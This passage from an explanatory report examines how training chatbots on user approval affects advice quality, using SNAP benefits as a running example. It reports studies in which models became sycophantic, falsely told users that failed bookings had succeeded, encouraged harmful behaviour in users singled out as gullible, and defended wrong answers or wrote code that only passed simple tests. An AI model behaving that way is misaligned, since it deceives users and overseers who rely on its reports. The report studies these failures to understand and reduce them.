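The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found the chatbot less accurate than the official figure of 90%, but the group's sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Tax may also be harder than other topics for this chatbot. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), an article on the same tests, notes that the chatbot uses general guidance and not HMRC's more detailed manuals.

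### Can caseworkers tell?

Caseworkers know much more about benefits than most people who ask a chatbot, so they should be better at spotting wrong answers. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people in California apply for SNAP and other programmes. The caseworkers had about four years of experience on average.

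Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about invented clients, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The topics came from mistakes that state agencies often make, so the questions were difficult. At least two experts who had audited SNAP cases confirmed each correct answer. Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use Google or a chatbot of their own.

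Researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without help and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. With help from SNAP experts, the researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini responses. They picked the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and, for 35 questions, also the most plausible wrong one. This let them set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot, from 53% to 100%.

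| Suggestions the caseworkers saw | Number of caseworkers | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average, because a chatbot that is right 53% of the time is slightly better than a caseworker who is right 49% of the time. Good suggestions helped much more, but the benefit levelled off. On the hardest questions, caseworkers given perfect suggestions averaged only 65%, though they could have scored 100% by copying them. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and expect it to matter more than wrong suggestions as chatbots improve.

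Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate, though. On the 35 questions that had one, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without help, 73% with a correct suggestion, and only 18.5% with a wrong one. The drop was largest on easy questions. Caseworkers got 75% of these right by themselves, and a wrong suggestion cut that by about two-thirds. Many of them must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

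Caseworkers rejected good suggestions and accepted bad ones because they couldn't tell them apart. At the end of the test, those who had seen suggestions estimated on average that 76% had been correct, while the true average was about 86%. The correlation between a caseworker's estimate and her chatbot's true accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. With 94 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.24, so the estimates were at best a weak guide to accuracy. Caseworkers reported using about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot didn't vary noticeably with its quality.

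About three-quarters of the caseworkers rated the suggestions very or extremely helpful. Those ratings are reasonable for the group as a whole, because more than half had seen suggestions that were at least 96% correct. But if caseworkers rate a chatbot by how accurate they believe it is, those using one that is 60% accurate would be almost as likely to approve of it as those using one that is 98% accurate.

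Some features of the experiment probably made the suggestions harder to judge than they would be at work. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestions, and a typical error may be easier to spot. The suggestions had no citations, whereas the real chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, shows passages from the policy documents. At work, caseworkers can also normally look up a rule or ask a colleague. In the experiment, 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check, though the results were much the same without them.

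Other features of the study made the chatbot look more useful than it might be in practice. The caseworkers didn't have to write their own questions, and they chose from a short list of answers. Nava's chatbot got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% when the researchers asked the same questions without the options.

The experiment casts doubt on whether developers can fix uninformed user ratings by paying professionals to rate the answers instead. If caseworkers can't tell a chatbot that is right half the time from one that is nearly always right, training on their overall impressions would do little to favor the better one. Raters in RLHF usually compare two answers to the same question, which may be easier than judging a chatbot overall. A caseworker who sees a flat no beside "it depends on your state" might remember that many states have dropped the savings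 limit. Gosciak and colleagues didn't test such comparisons.

Seeing a wrong answer on the screen makes people less likely to find the right one. A developer could therefore ask raters to write down their own answer before they see the chatbot's, although only 38% of those answers would have been correct on the 35 questions in this test. Caseworkers spent a median of less than 40 seconds on each question, whereas the auditors who prepared the test had to establish the correct answer to each one and have a second expert confirm it. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that questions checked in this way could also help train and audit chatbots.

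## What happened when models were trained on users' immediate approval?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

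OpenAI had added the ratings as an extra reward signal. It considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen even if the main signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.6. If the thumbs signal has a quarter of the main signal's weight, the frank reply scores higher, 1.05 to 0.95. If it has three-quarters of the weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.25 to 1.15.

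OpenAI couldn't say how much of the problem came from the ratings. The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

The tests before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. People in a small user trial also seemed to like it, but the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it largely measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions, which it later described as the wrong call.

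OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and by Sunday saw that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, that weekend, so feedback may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it. Anyone reading a conversation can see excessive flattery. But if the update had also made the model more likely to give the mother in Ohio the wrong savings limit, that weekend's feedback would probably not have shown it.

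### Training on hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, but Han and colleagues varied only how much users' approval counted. They trained three versions of a Meta chatbot. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, as predicted by models trained on annotators' judgements. Two were also rewarded for answers that users were likely to mark with a heart. The team then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

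| | No reward for hearts | Small reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The chatbot got them mostly by becoming more cheerful. It also learned to say goodbye, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart. The version with the largest reward for hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing.

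Both heart-trained versions ended about half as many replies with a question. Many of the lost questions were probably polite offers such as "How can I help you further?", so the number of useful questions may not have halved. But a benefits chatbot needs to ask more questions.

Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model that predicted hearts ranked them correctly about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier chatbots also closely tracked how the rate of hearts changed when real users tried them. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Users did give hearts to factual answers, but only to ones they believed were correct, and the hearts couldn't show whether the users were right. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

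The helpfulness score predicts what annotators would think of an answer, so its 16% fall doesn't mean that 16% more answers were wrong. Han and colleagues didn't report how the chatbot's factual accuracy changed.

### Why another Meta team stopped short of direct training

*CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers trained programs to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or keep chatting. In a small study, these predictions mostly agreed with a reward model based on trained annotators' comparisons. But the developers judged the predictions unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning because a chatbot could exploit four biases in them.

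Users' immediate ratings make clarifying questions look bad. People also tend to give a thumbs up as they leave, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the program learns to reward flattery and farewells. Han and colleagues saw the same habit with heart reactions.

The program can also score well by recognising the topic, because the balance of positive and negative reactions differs widely between, say, romantic role-play and requests for images. If nine in ten ratings are positive on one topic and only four in ten on another, the program can predict many ratings correctly without judging the answers. Questions about benefits might get low scores simply because the people who ask them are often short of money and worried.

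Finally, the program gives too much weight to the user's earlier mood. Someone who has been delighted for ten messages will probably like the eleventh, so the program predicts a thumbs up even if it is bad. A benefits chatbot that gives five good answers and then wrongly tells the user they don't qualify could get a high score for that answer too.

Instead, the developers used the predictions in *rejection sampling*. The model writes several answers to a user's message, a scoring system ranks them, and the chatbot learns to imitate the best one if its score is high enough. The predicted thumbs were only an additional score, and the annotators' comparisons remained the main source of reward. This limits the damage because the thumbs can only help choose among answers already written, whereas in direct reinforcement learning the chatbot can keep changing its answers in whatever direction raises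 the score.

The team had also seen that a rising score can be misleading. A reward model based on users' conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, based on internal test conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. With version 12, real users used the characters about as regularly as before, but those who used them were 2.9% less engaged. The developers now treat a rate above 65% as a warning sign that the chatbot has learned to raise its reward-model score rather than to please users.

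This safeguard worked because the company wanted engagement and could measure it. It would not help with wrong advice about benefits, because people who get such advice may use the chatbot just as much.

### When users can't see what went wrong

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when users can't see its failures. The researchers started with a small, safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other AI models simulated the users and supplied the feedback. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations the simulated users had rated highest and lowest, then collected new ones.

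In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned not to admit it. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded or carried on as if it had never tried. It also tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

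A traveller who is falsely told that a booking went through will find out at the airport, long after giving the answer a thumbs up. If they decide to stay at home instead, they may never find out that the booking failed, just as the mother in Ohio never learns that she qualified.

Another setting involved users who wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence. Williams and colleagues varied the share of these users who would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when that share was only 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on it. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. This makes the problem hard to find, because if 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 36% chance of seeing none of them.

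Similarly, a chatbot giving benefits advice might learn to answer carefully when someone writes like a caseworker and to give everyone else a quick, confident no, though Williams and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

The usual remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

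Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected bad behavior and designed simulated users who would reward it. The experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real users give it. The booking result depends less on unusual users, because almost anyone who can't see that a booking failed might thank the chatbot for falsely confirming it.

### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

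In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs. For each task, they asked real people to judge 250 answers from before RLHF and 250 from after it. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more money for correct judgements.

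They ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question and the other on the public's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people checking programs tend to try only a few simple cases.

| Task and reward | Increase in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
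|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers barely became more accurate. The reading model learned to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments, selective quotations and invented statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the checkers' simple tests even when it was wrong. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for truly correct answers, accuracy improved and people mistook wrong answers for right ones far less often.

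Later work casts serious doubt on these results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs. The code for the reading task cut the passages so short that, in nearly nine out of ten examples, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer and could earn more reward only by becoming more persuasive. They corrected and reran only the version that used general preferences, and training then made the answers much more accurate instead of more misleading.

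Carroll was also one of the lead researchers on the booking experiment. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Their correction suggests that a model that can find the right answer may learn to give it, because people tend to approve of correct answers. But some questions about benefits resemble the flawed version. The mother with $10,000 doesn't say she lives in Ohio, so a chatbot that answers immediately lacks a fact it needs. If training also discourages it from asking where she lives, sounding convincing may be the easiest way to win her approval.

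*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives further evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. Quoting only the federal savings limit to the mother in Ohio would mislead her in much the same way. Liang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their comparison model, which they trained on immediate ratings instead of hindsight ratings.

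### What users know that AI judges miss

Despite these results, ignoring users and letting a strong AI model judge the answers instead can throw away useful information, as *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found.

The researchers took good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and planted mistakes in them, for example by deleting a crucial detail or swapping cause and effect. They then asked a larger and a smaller AI model to improve the flawed answers, with or without feedback from a simulated user. The table shows how often each model fixed the planted mistake. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample.

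| What the simulated user says | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling a model only that its answer was wrong, which is roughly the information a thumbs down gives, helped, but a specific complaint helped much more. Feedback from real conversations also raised the share of problems fixed, from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

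An AI judge often failed to prefer answers that feedback had improved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared answers revised with and without feedback in cases where only the one revised with feedback fixed the problem. For the larger model, the judge preferred the fixed answer in only 55% of the cases with planted mistakes and 34% of those from real conversations. In the rest, it preferred the unfixed answer or called a tie. It seemed to overvalue improvements in style.

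AI models also had more trouble judging mistakes they couldn't fix alone. As a judge, the larger model picked the right answer 88% of the time on problems it could solve alone, but only 72% of the time on problems it had needed feedback to solve. An AI judge that doesn't know Ohio has no savings limit might therefore approve the incorrect "no", as the mother did. If she later reported that a caseworker had corrected her, the developer would learn something the judge didn't know.

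But in that case she would have discovered the error. In the experiment with planted mistakes, the program that wrote the user's feedback had exact information about what was wrong. In the real conversations, the users had noticed something to complain about. The results from real conversations are also less certain, because the automated check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with a human reviewer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the feedback only to revise individual answers, though they expect it to help with retraining a model too.

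### Learning from reactions every night

Kongsilp retrained small models on users' reactions. The models served simulated customers by day and learned each night from the conversations that seemed to have gone well. The experiments consisted of 127 runs, some lasting a year.

In the simulated shop, where customers could see the outcome, a model trained only on real successes improved its score from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. When a program chose the training examples based on customers' reactions, the result depended on how well it interpreted them. With an earlier version of the program, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. The model had failed to buy anything, but customers had politely thanked it for trying, and the program had counted their thanks as approval.

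With the stricter version, which learned nothing from polite thanks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached by learning from real successes. So a model can learn something from users' reactions when users can see the outcome and the program doesn't count politeness as success. But by day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though nearly all of their lessons were still real successes. They got only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the model that learned from every real success. Kongsilp couldn't explain the decline.

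Letting the model judge its own work was no better. In five runs of a year each, a model that judged itself using the customers' comments peaked in the first week and ended the year with an average score of 5.

When the larger of the two models learned from customers' reactions in the customer service test, its completion rate on the test tasks fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Most of the lessons came from failures that customers hadn't noticed. Part of the fall had another cause, since the same model fell to 13% when it learned only from real successes. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the model ended at 2% after learning from reactions, compared with 35% after learning from real successes.

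Customers' reactions on these airline tasks were misleading even before any training. The program classified their final messages as approval after 30% of the failed tasks but only 6% of the successful ones. One possible reason is that success sometimes meant correctly refusing a request, and customers may be happier when an agent breaks a rule to help them. A benefits chatbot that learned from such reactions could learn to tell the mother in Texas that she qualifies. Reactions were a useful guide in the retail tasks, where the program classified final messages as approval after 50% of the successes and only 6% of the failures.

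Kongsilp's models were tiny by current standards, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase. Larger models might be less affected by a few misleading examples. But if a customer says thanks without knowing that the booking failed, even a larger model can't learn about the failure from that response.

### Which mistakes user feedback corrects

User feedback works best for mistakes that people can check against what they know or will soon see. A shopper sees that the shoes are the wrong size. The mother in Ohio can tell the chatbot that it has confused Ohio with Iowa, or that she has one child, not two. If the developer trains on these complaints, especially specific ones, later users may get better answers. But the mother can't correct a false statement about Ohio's savings limit.

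The experiments also suggest that training on immediate approval makes a chatbot tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4o agreed with people too much, and the booking assistant reported success when it had failed. A benefits chatbot trained this way would probably be more likely to tell people wrongly that they qualify, or to give them false reassurance. The evidence that such training also leads a chatbot to tell people wrongly that they don't qualify is weaker and less direct. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and sounds more certain will sometimes give an entitled person that answer, but her disappointment may lower its reward.

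None of these studies counted benefits that people failed to claim because of a chatbot's advice. The booking and customer service experiments come closest, but their users were simulated. A more direct test would train two copies of a benefits chatbot, one with users' ratings and one without, and have experts count how often each turned away people entitled to benefits.

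## Does it help to ask for the rating after the consequences are known?

Users usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so one remedy is to ask them later. But training needs thousands of ratings, real consequences can take months, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to collect their opinions. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, has four steps:

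1. A user, normally an AI model playing one, asks the chatbot for advice.
2. The user acts on the advice, for example by buying a television or leaving the shop.
3. A *world model*, an AI model that predicts what happens next, works out the result, and the user learns whether the television has the feature she wanted.
4. The user rates the conversation, or chooses the better of two conversations.

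The developer then trains the chatbot on these hindsight ratings in the usual way.

### Why false hopes stop paying off

In simplified notation, Liang and colleagues' foresight and hindsight values are

$$\text{foresight value} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{beliefs}}[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N]$$

$$\text{hindsight value} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{world}}[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N]$$

where *r*₁ is what the user gains or loses in the first step after the conversation, *r*₂ in the next step, and so on. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over possible futures. For the foresight value, these are the futures the user imagines. For the hindsight value, they are the futures that the world, or a simulation of it, actually produces.

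Suppose the mother in Texas, who isn't entitled to SNAP, thinks she has a 20% chance of getting it until the chatbot wrongly tells her she's eligible, which raises her estimate to 90%. If an award is worth $3,000 and a failed claim costs $50, the foresight value of applying rises from $560 to $2,695. The hindsight value is −$50 however hopeful she was, because her beliefs don't change the agency's decision.

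Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight gets more reliable the further ahead it looks. Let *R* be the gap between the best and worst result possible in a single step, and let each step count for a fraction γ of the one before. Looking *N* steps ahead then misjudges the difference in value between two chatbots by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}\,R$$

If γ is 0.9, this limit is 9*R* with no lookahead, about 2.5*R* after 12 steps and 0.2*R* after 36. The proof assumes that the user correctly judges everything she has gained so far and that the steps follow the real world, which simulated steps may not do.

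### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping test, a customer chooses among three products. She has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and wants the cheapest product that meets it. The chatbot knows more about the products than she does, but its list of features is also incomplete.

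The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and used a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customers. They scored each result by its *true utility*, a measure of how well the customer's decision served her, with 0 for buying nothing. When Llama-2-7b was trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, its customers averaged −0.71, which is worse than buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings raised the average to 0.18. A simpler training method that skips the reward model gave a similar result, with an average of −0.51 for immediate ratings and 0.18 for hindsight ratings.

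In ten shopping scenarios, each with 30 human participants, the AI-simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its buying decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

Another 200 people then tried chatbots based on Llama-3-8b. Each person could ask about the required feature or the price, read an answer the model had generated in advance, and decide whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

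| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returns) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, and a company that chose the one with the higher average would have picked the worse chatbot. Immediate ratings rose and fell with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but had no significant relationship with it for the other. Honest advice may therefore make immediate ratings more useful, because it gives users accurate information to base their ratings on.

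The benefits also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8b's average accuracy was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

This is good evidence that hindsight reduces false promises, but much weaker evidence about answers that wrongly say no, because the shop produced few of them. *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared what Llama-3-8b claimed about the cheapest product before and after training on immediate satisfaction.

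| What the chatbot knew about the feature | What it claimed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product lacks it | The product has it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing | The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product has it | The product lacks it | 3.7% | 1.2% |

Training on immediate satisfaction made wrong "yes" answers far more common and wrong "no" answers rarer. The errors left for hindsight training to correct were therefore mostly wrong "yes" answers, which a customer discovers as soon as she unpacks the television.

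### The customer who leaves with nothing

In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. If a chatbot had falsely told one of them that no television in the shop had 8K resolution, her second rating would have been based on the same false belief as her first. The error wouldn't have shown up in the utility measure either, because buying nothing scores 0 even when a suitable product was available.

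Hindsight can also fail when the customer does buy something. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them. The chatbot's information about option C ($584) didn't mention the racks. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The hindsight-trained chatbot said A was the only option that met her requirement, so she bought A and paid $180 more than she needed to.

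A customer's dishwasher arrives with the adjustable racks the chatbot promised. She never learns that dishwasher B, which she didn't choose, had them too. The chatbot's false statement about B was a small wrong, but she has no reason to lower her rating. Liang and colleagues explain that the rater had no information about the products she didn't choose, and they warn that training on these later ratings might still encourage a chatbot to hide prices or deceive people about them.

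*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between scoring a choice by what happened afterwards and scoring it by how far it fell short of the best choice available. If the mother in Ohio is told no and doesn't apply, the first method gives a score of $0, while the second counts the $3,000 she missed. The paper also argues that people naturally compare what happened with what might have happened. But the mother can't make that comparison with an award she doesn't believe she could have received.

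### SNAP with partial and oracle hindsight

Liang and colleagues distinguish two versions of their method. With *partial hindsight*, the rater sees only some of the information about the outcome, as people usually do in real life. With *oracle hindsight*, she sees all of it, including what she would have got from the options she turned down. The table shows both versions for the question about $10,000 in savings, assuming each mother follows the chatbot's advice.

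| State and answer | What partial hindsight shows | What oracle hindsight adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, "apply" | She gets $562 a month. | Not applying would have left her with nothing. |
| Ohio, "you don't qualify" | She gets no letter and no money. | Applying would have brought her $562 a month. |
| Texas, "apply" | She gets a refusal. | Not applying would have saved her the trouble. |
| Texas, "you don't qualify" | She gets no letter and no money. | Applying would have led to a refusal. |

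Under partial hindsight, users can't tell a correct no from a wrong one, so what a chatbot learns depends on how they rate a no they have no reason to doubt. Suppose they give that no a 4, advice that led to an award a 5, and advice that led to a refusal a 2. If *p* is the probability that someone is entitled, "apply" gets an average rating of 2 + 3*p*. This exceeds 4 only when *p* is above two-thirds, so the chatbot would learn to say no to people with an even chance of getting the benefit.

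Oracle hindsight improves on this. If people give a 1 to a "no" that they now know was wrong, the average rating for a "no" falls to 4 − 3*p*, and "apply" gets the higher average rating when *p* is above 33%. That threshold is still far above the 1.6% implied by the true costs, because people can't show on a scale from 1 to 5 that losing $3,000 is sixty times as bad as losing $50.

A developer could score the simulated outcomes in dollars instead of using ratings, and partial hindsight would then be enough. A "no" always scores $0, and "apply" scores more on average when *p* is above 1.6%. For a group with a 10% chance of being entitled, "apply" would gain an average of $255 per person. So scoring inaction as $0 does no harm if training also counts what similar people gain by applying, but replacing that $0 with a satisfied user's rating of 4 does.

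Comparing two conversations could help in the same way. In Liang and colleagues' training, the AI customer talks to two shops' chatbots and chooses the better one. A rater who saw two simulated futures for the mother in Ohio, one with $562 a month and one without, would easily choose the better answer. But the chatbot can learn from the comparison only if its two answers differ. If it says no 80% of the time, the answers differ in 32% of pairs. If it says no 95% of the time, they differ in fewer than 10%. The chatbot would therefore be corrected least on the questions it most consistently gets wrong.

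Real users can't make this comparison at all, since each of them lives through only one of the two futures.

### What the simulator would have to know

In the shop, checking whether a product met the requirement was easy because every scenario came with a list of features. A simulator for SNAP would need the mother's state, Ohio, which her question doesn't mention, and the fact that Ohio has no savings limit. It would also need the rules on income and household members, the current benefit amounts, and the date, since the rules change. Then it would have to predict whether she would finish the application. In the Pennsylvania experiment, most people didn't enrol even when offered help.

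If the simulator gets the rule wrong, hindsight can make training worse. Suppose it makes the same mistake as the chatbot and treats $10,000 as too much in Ohio. When the chatbot correctly tells the mother to apply, the simulator shows her a refusal, and she rates the answer 2. When the chatbot wrongly tells her no, the simulator uses oracle hindsight to tell her that a claim would have failed, and she rates the answer 4.

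Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the large world model with Llama-2-7b, the same small model they were training. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for training on immediate ratings. This suggests that a fairly crude simulator can still help. But the small model had to predict the results of a purchase in an invented shop, where a mistake about one customer needn't affect the next. An error about Ohio's savings limit would affect every Ohio family with savings in the same way, and running more simulations wouldn't average it out.

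*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) tests a related method, in which a model improves its advice after seeing a simulation of the long-term consequences. In one example, a manager asks about a workaround for emissions tests, much like the one that led to the Volkswagen scandal. The researchers left out the year and the names to keep the model from recalling the case. Its first answer missed the danger, but its answer after the simulation included warnings of legal trouble and damage to the company's reputation. This is only one example, and a model may recognise a famous scandal without the names. Predicting the consequences also required only the general knowledge that companies caught cheating get into trouble, and a simulator can't work out each state's savings limit from general knowledge.

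A developer who had a simulator with accurate rules for every state could use it to check the chatbot's answers without asking anyone for a rating. Simulated hindsight would still help with questions that the rules don't settle, such as whether a small benefit is worth the paperwork or whether a long answer would lead someone to miss a deadline.

### How real people's ratings compare with later results

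University teaching offers evidence from real people on the timing of ratings. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses. All introductory calculus students had the same syllabus and exams. The professors divided the marking by question, so none of them could raise their own students' grades by marking generously. Students then had to take more advanced courses in mathematics, science and engineering, even if they had done badly in calculus.

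Professors with better student ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus but worse in the later courses. A professor's rank in the ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with their rank by calculus results and −0.31 with their rank by later results. The professor whose students did worst in later courses came sixth in the ratings. Even when asked how much they had learned, students gave higher scores to professors whose students later did worse.

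Carrell and West could only guess at the reason. Less experienced professors may have stuck to what was on the exam, while more experienced ones taught a deeper understanding that helped students later. Students who got a poor grade in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards.

The effects on students were small. A professor who was one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raised their results there by about 0.05 standard deviations. The negative correlation comes only from data on calculus professors. In an earlier version of the study, Carrell and West found that ratings across all subjects were poor predictors of later results, which is a weaker claim. It is safer to conclude that end-of-course ratings reveal little about a course's lasting value than that students generally punish good teaching.

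Nobody asked these students to rate their calculus professors again a year or two later, and doing so might not have helped. A student who struggles in engineering knows her grade, but not the grade she would have got after a different calculus course. Carrell and West found the difference by comparing large groups of randomly assigned students, which no individual student could do.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the same chatbot conversations twice. For two weeks, a browser extension prompted them for a rating after conversations on topics such as shopping, travel and homework, and again when an email arrived that seemed related. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

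When people changed their ratings, they usually lowered them. They lowered their trust rating in 32 of 40 changes and their accuracy rating in 20 of 23. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had so few people and mostly homework questions. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant change, and only barely (p = 0.045). Some of the decline could also be hindsight bias, where people judge an answer more harshly because they now know how things turned out.

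One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, and one of them replied that the policy no longer existed. She found out because she had repeated the answer to people who knew it was wrong. The mother in Ohio has no such colleagues, and because she never applies, the benefits office has no reason to email her. The extension would therefore never ask her for a second rating. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the extension can miss plans that people abandon. A developer could instead ask every user again after a month, but the mother would probably give the same rating.

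Asking people to think about the long term when they first rate an answer is easier than asking them to rate it again once the consequences are known. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined whether people's preferences between two answers to personal questions change when they consider long-term goals. The results suggest that current chatbots suit immediate preferences better than goals such as self-discovery and independent reasoning. Asking people to consider those goals may well improve ratings of advice about a career or a relationship, but it can't improve a rating that depends on a savings limit the rater is wrong about.

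In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that companies offer an optional version of their chatbots trained and tested on people's long-term well-being. Training would reward later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a goal. They acknowledge that such evidence is sparse and noisy, that companies rarely see what happens after a conversation, and that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. Their proposal concerns personal advice, where people often come to regret a bad decision. Regret would be a poor signal for benefits advice, because someone who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify, and believes it, doesn't know she has anything to regret.

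## Can records of what happened later be used for training?

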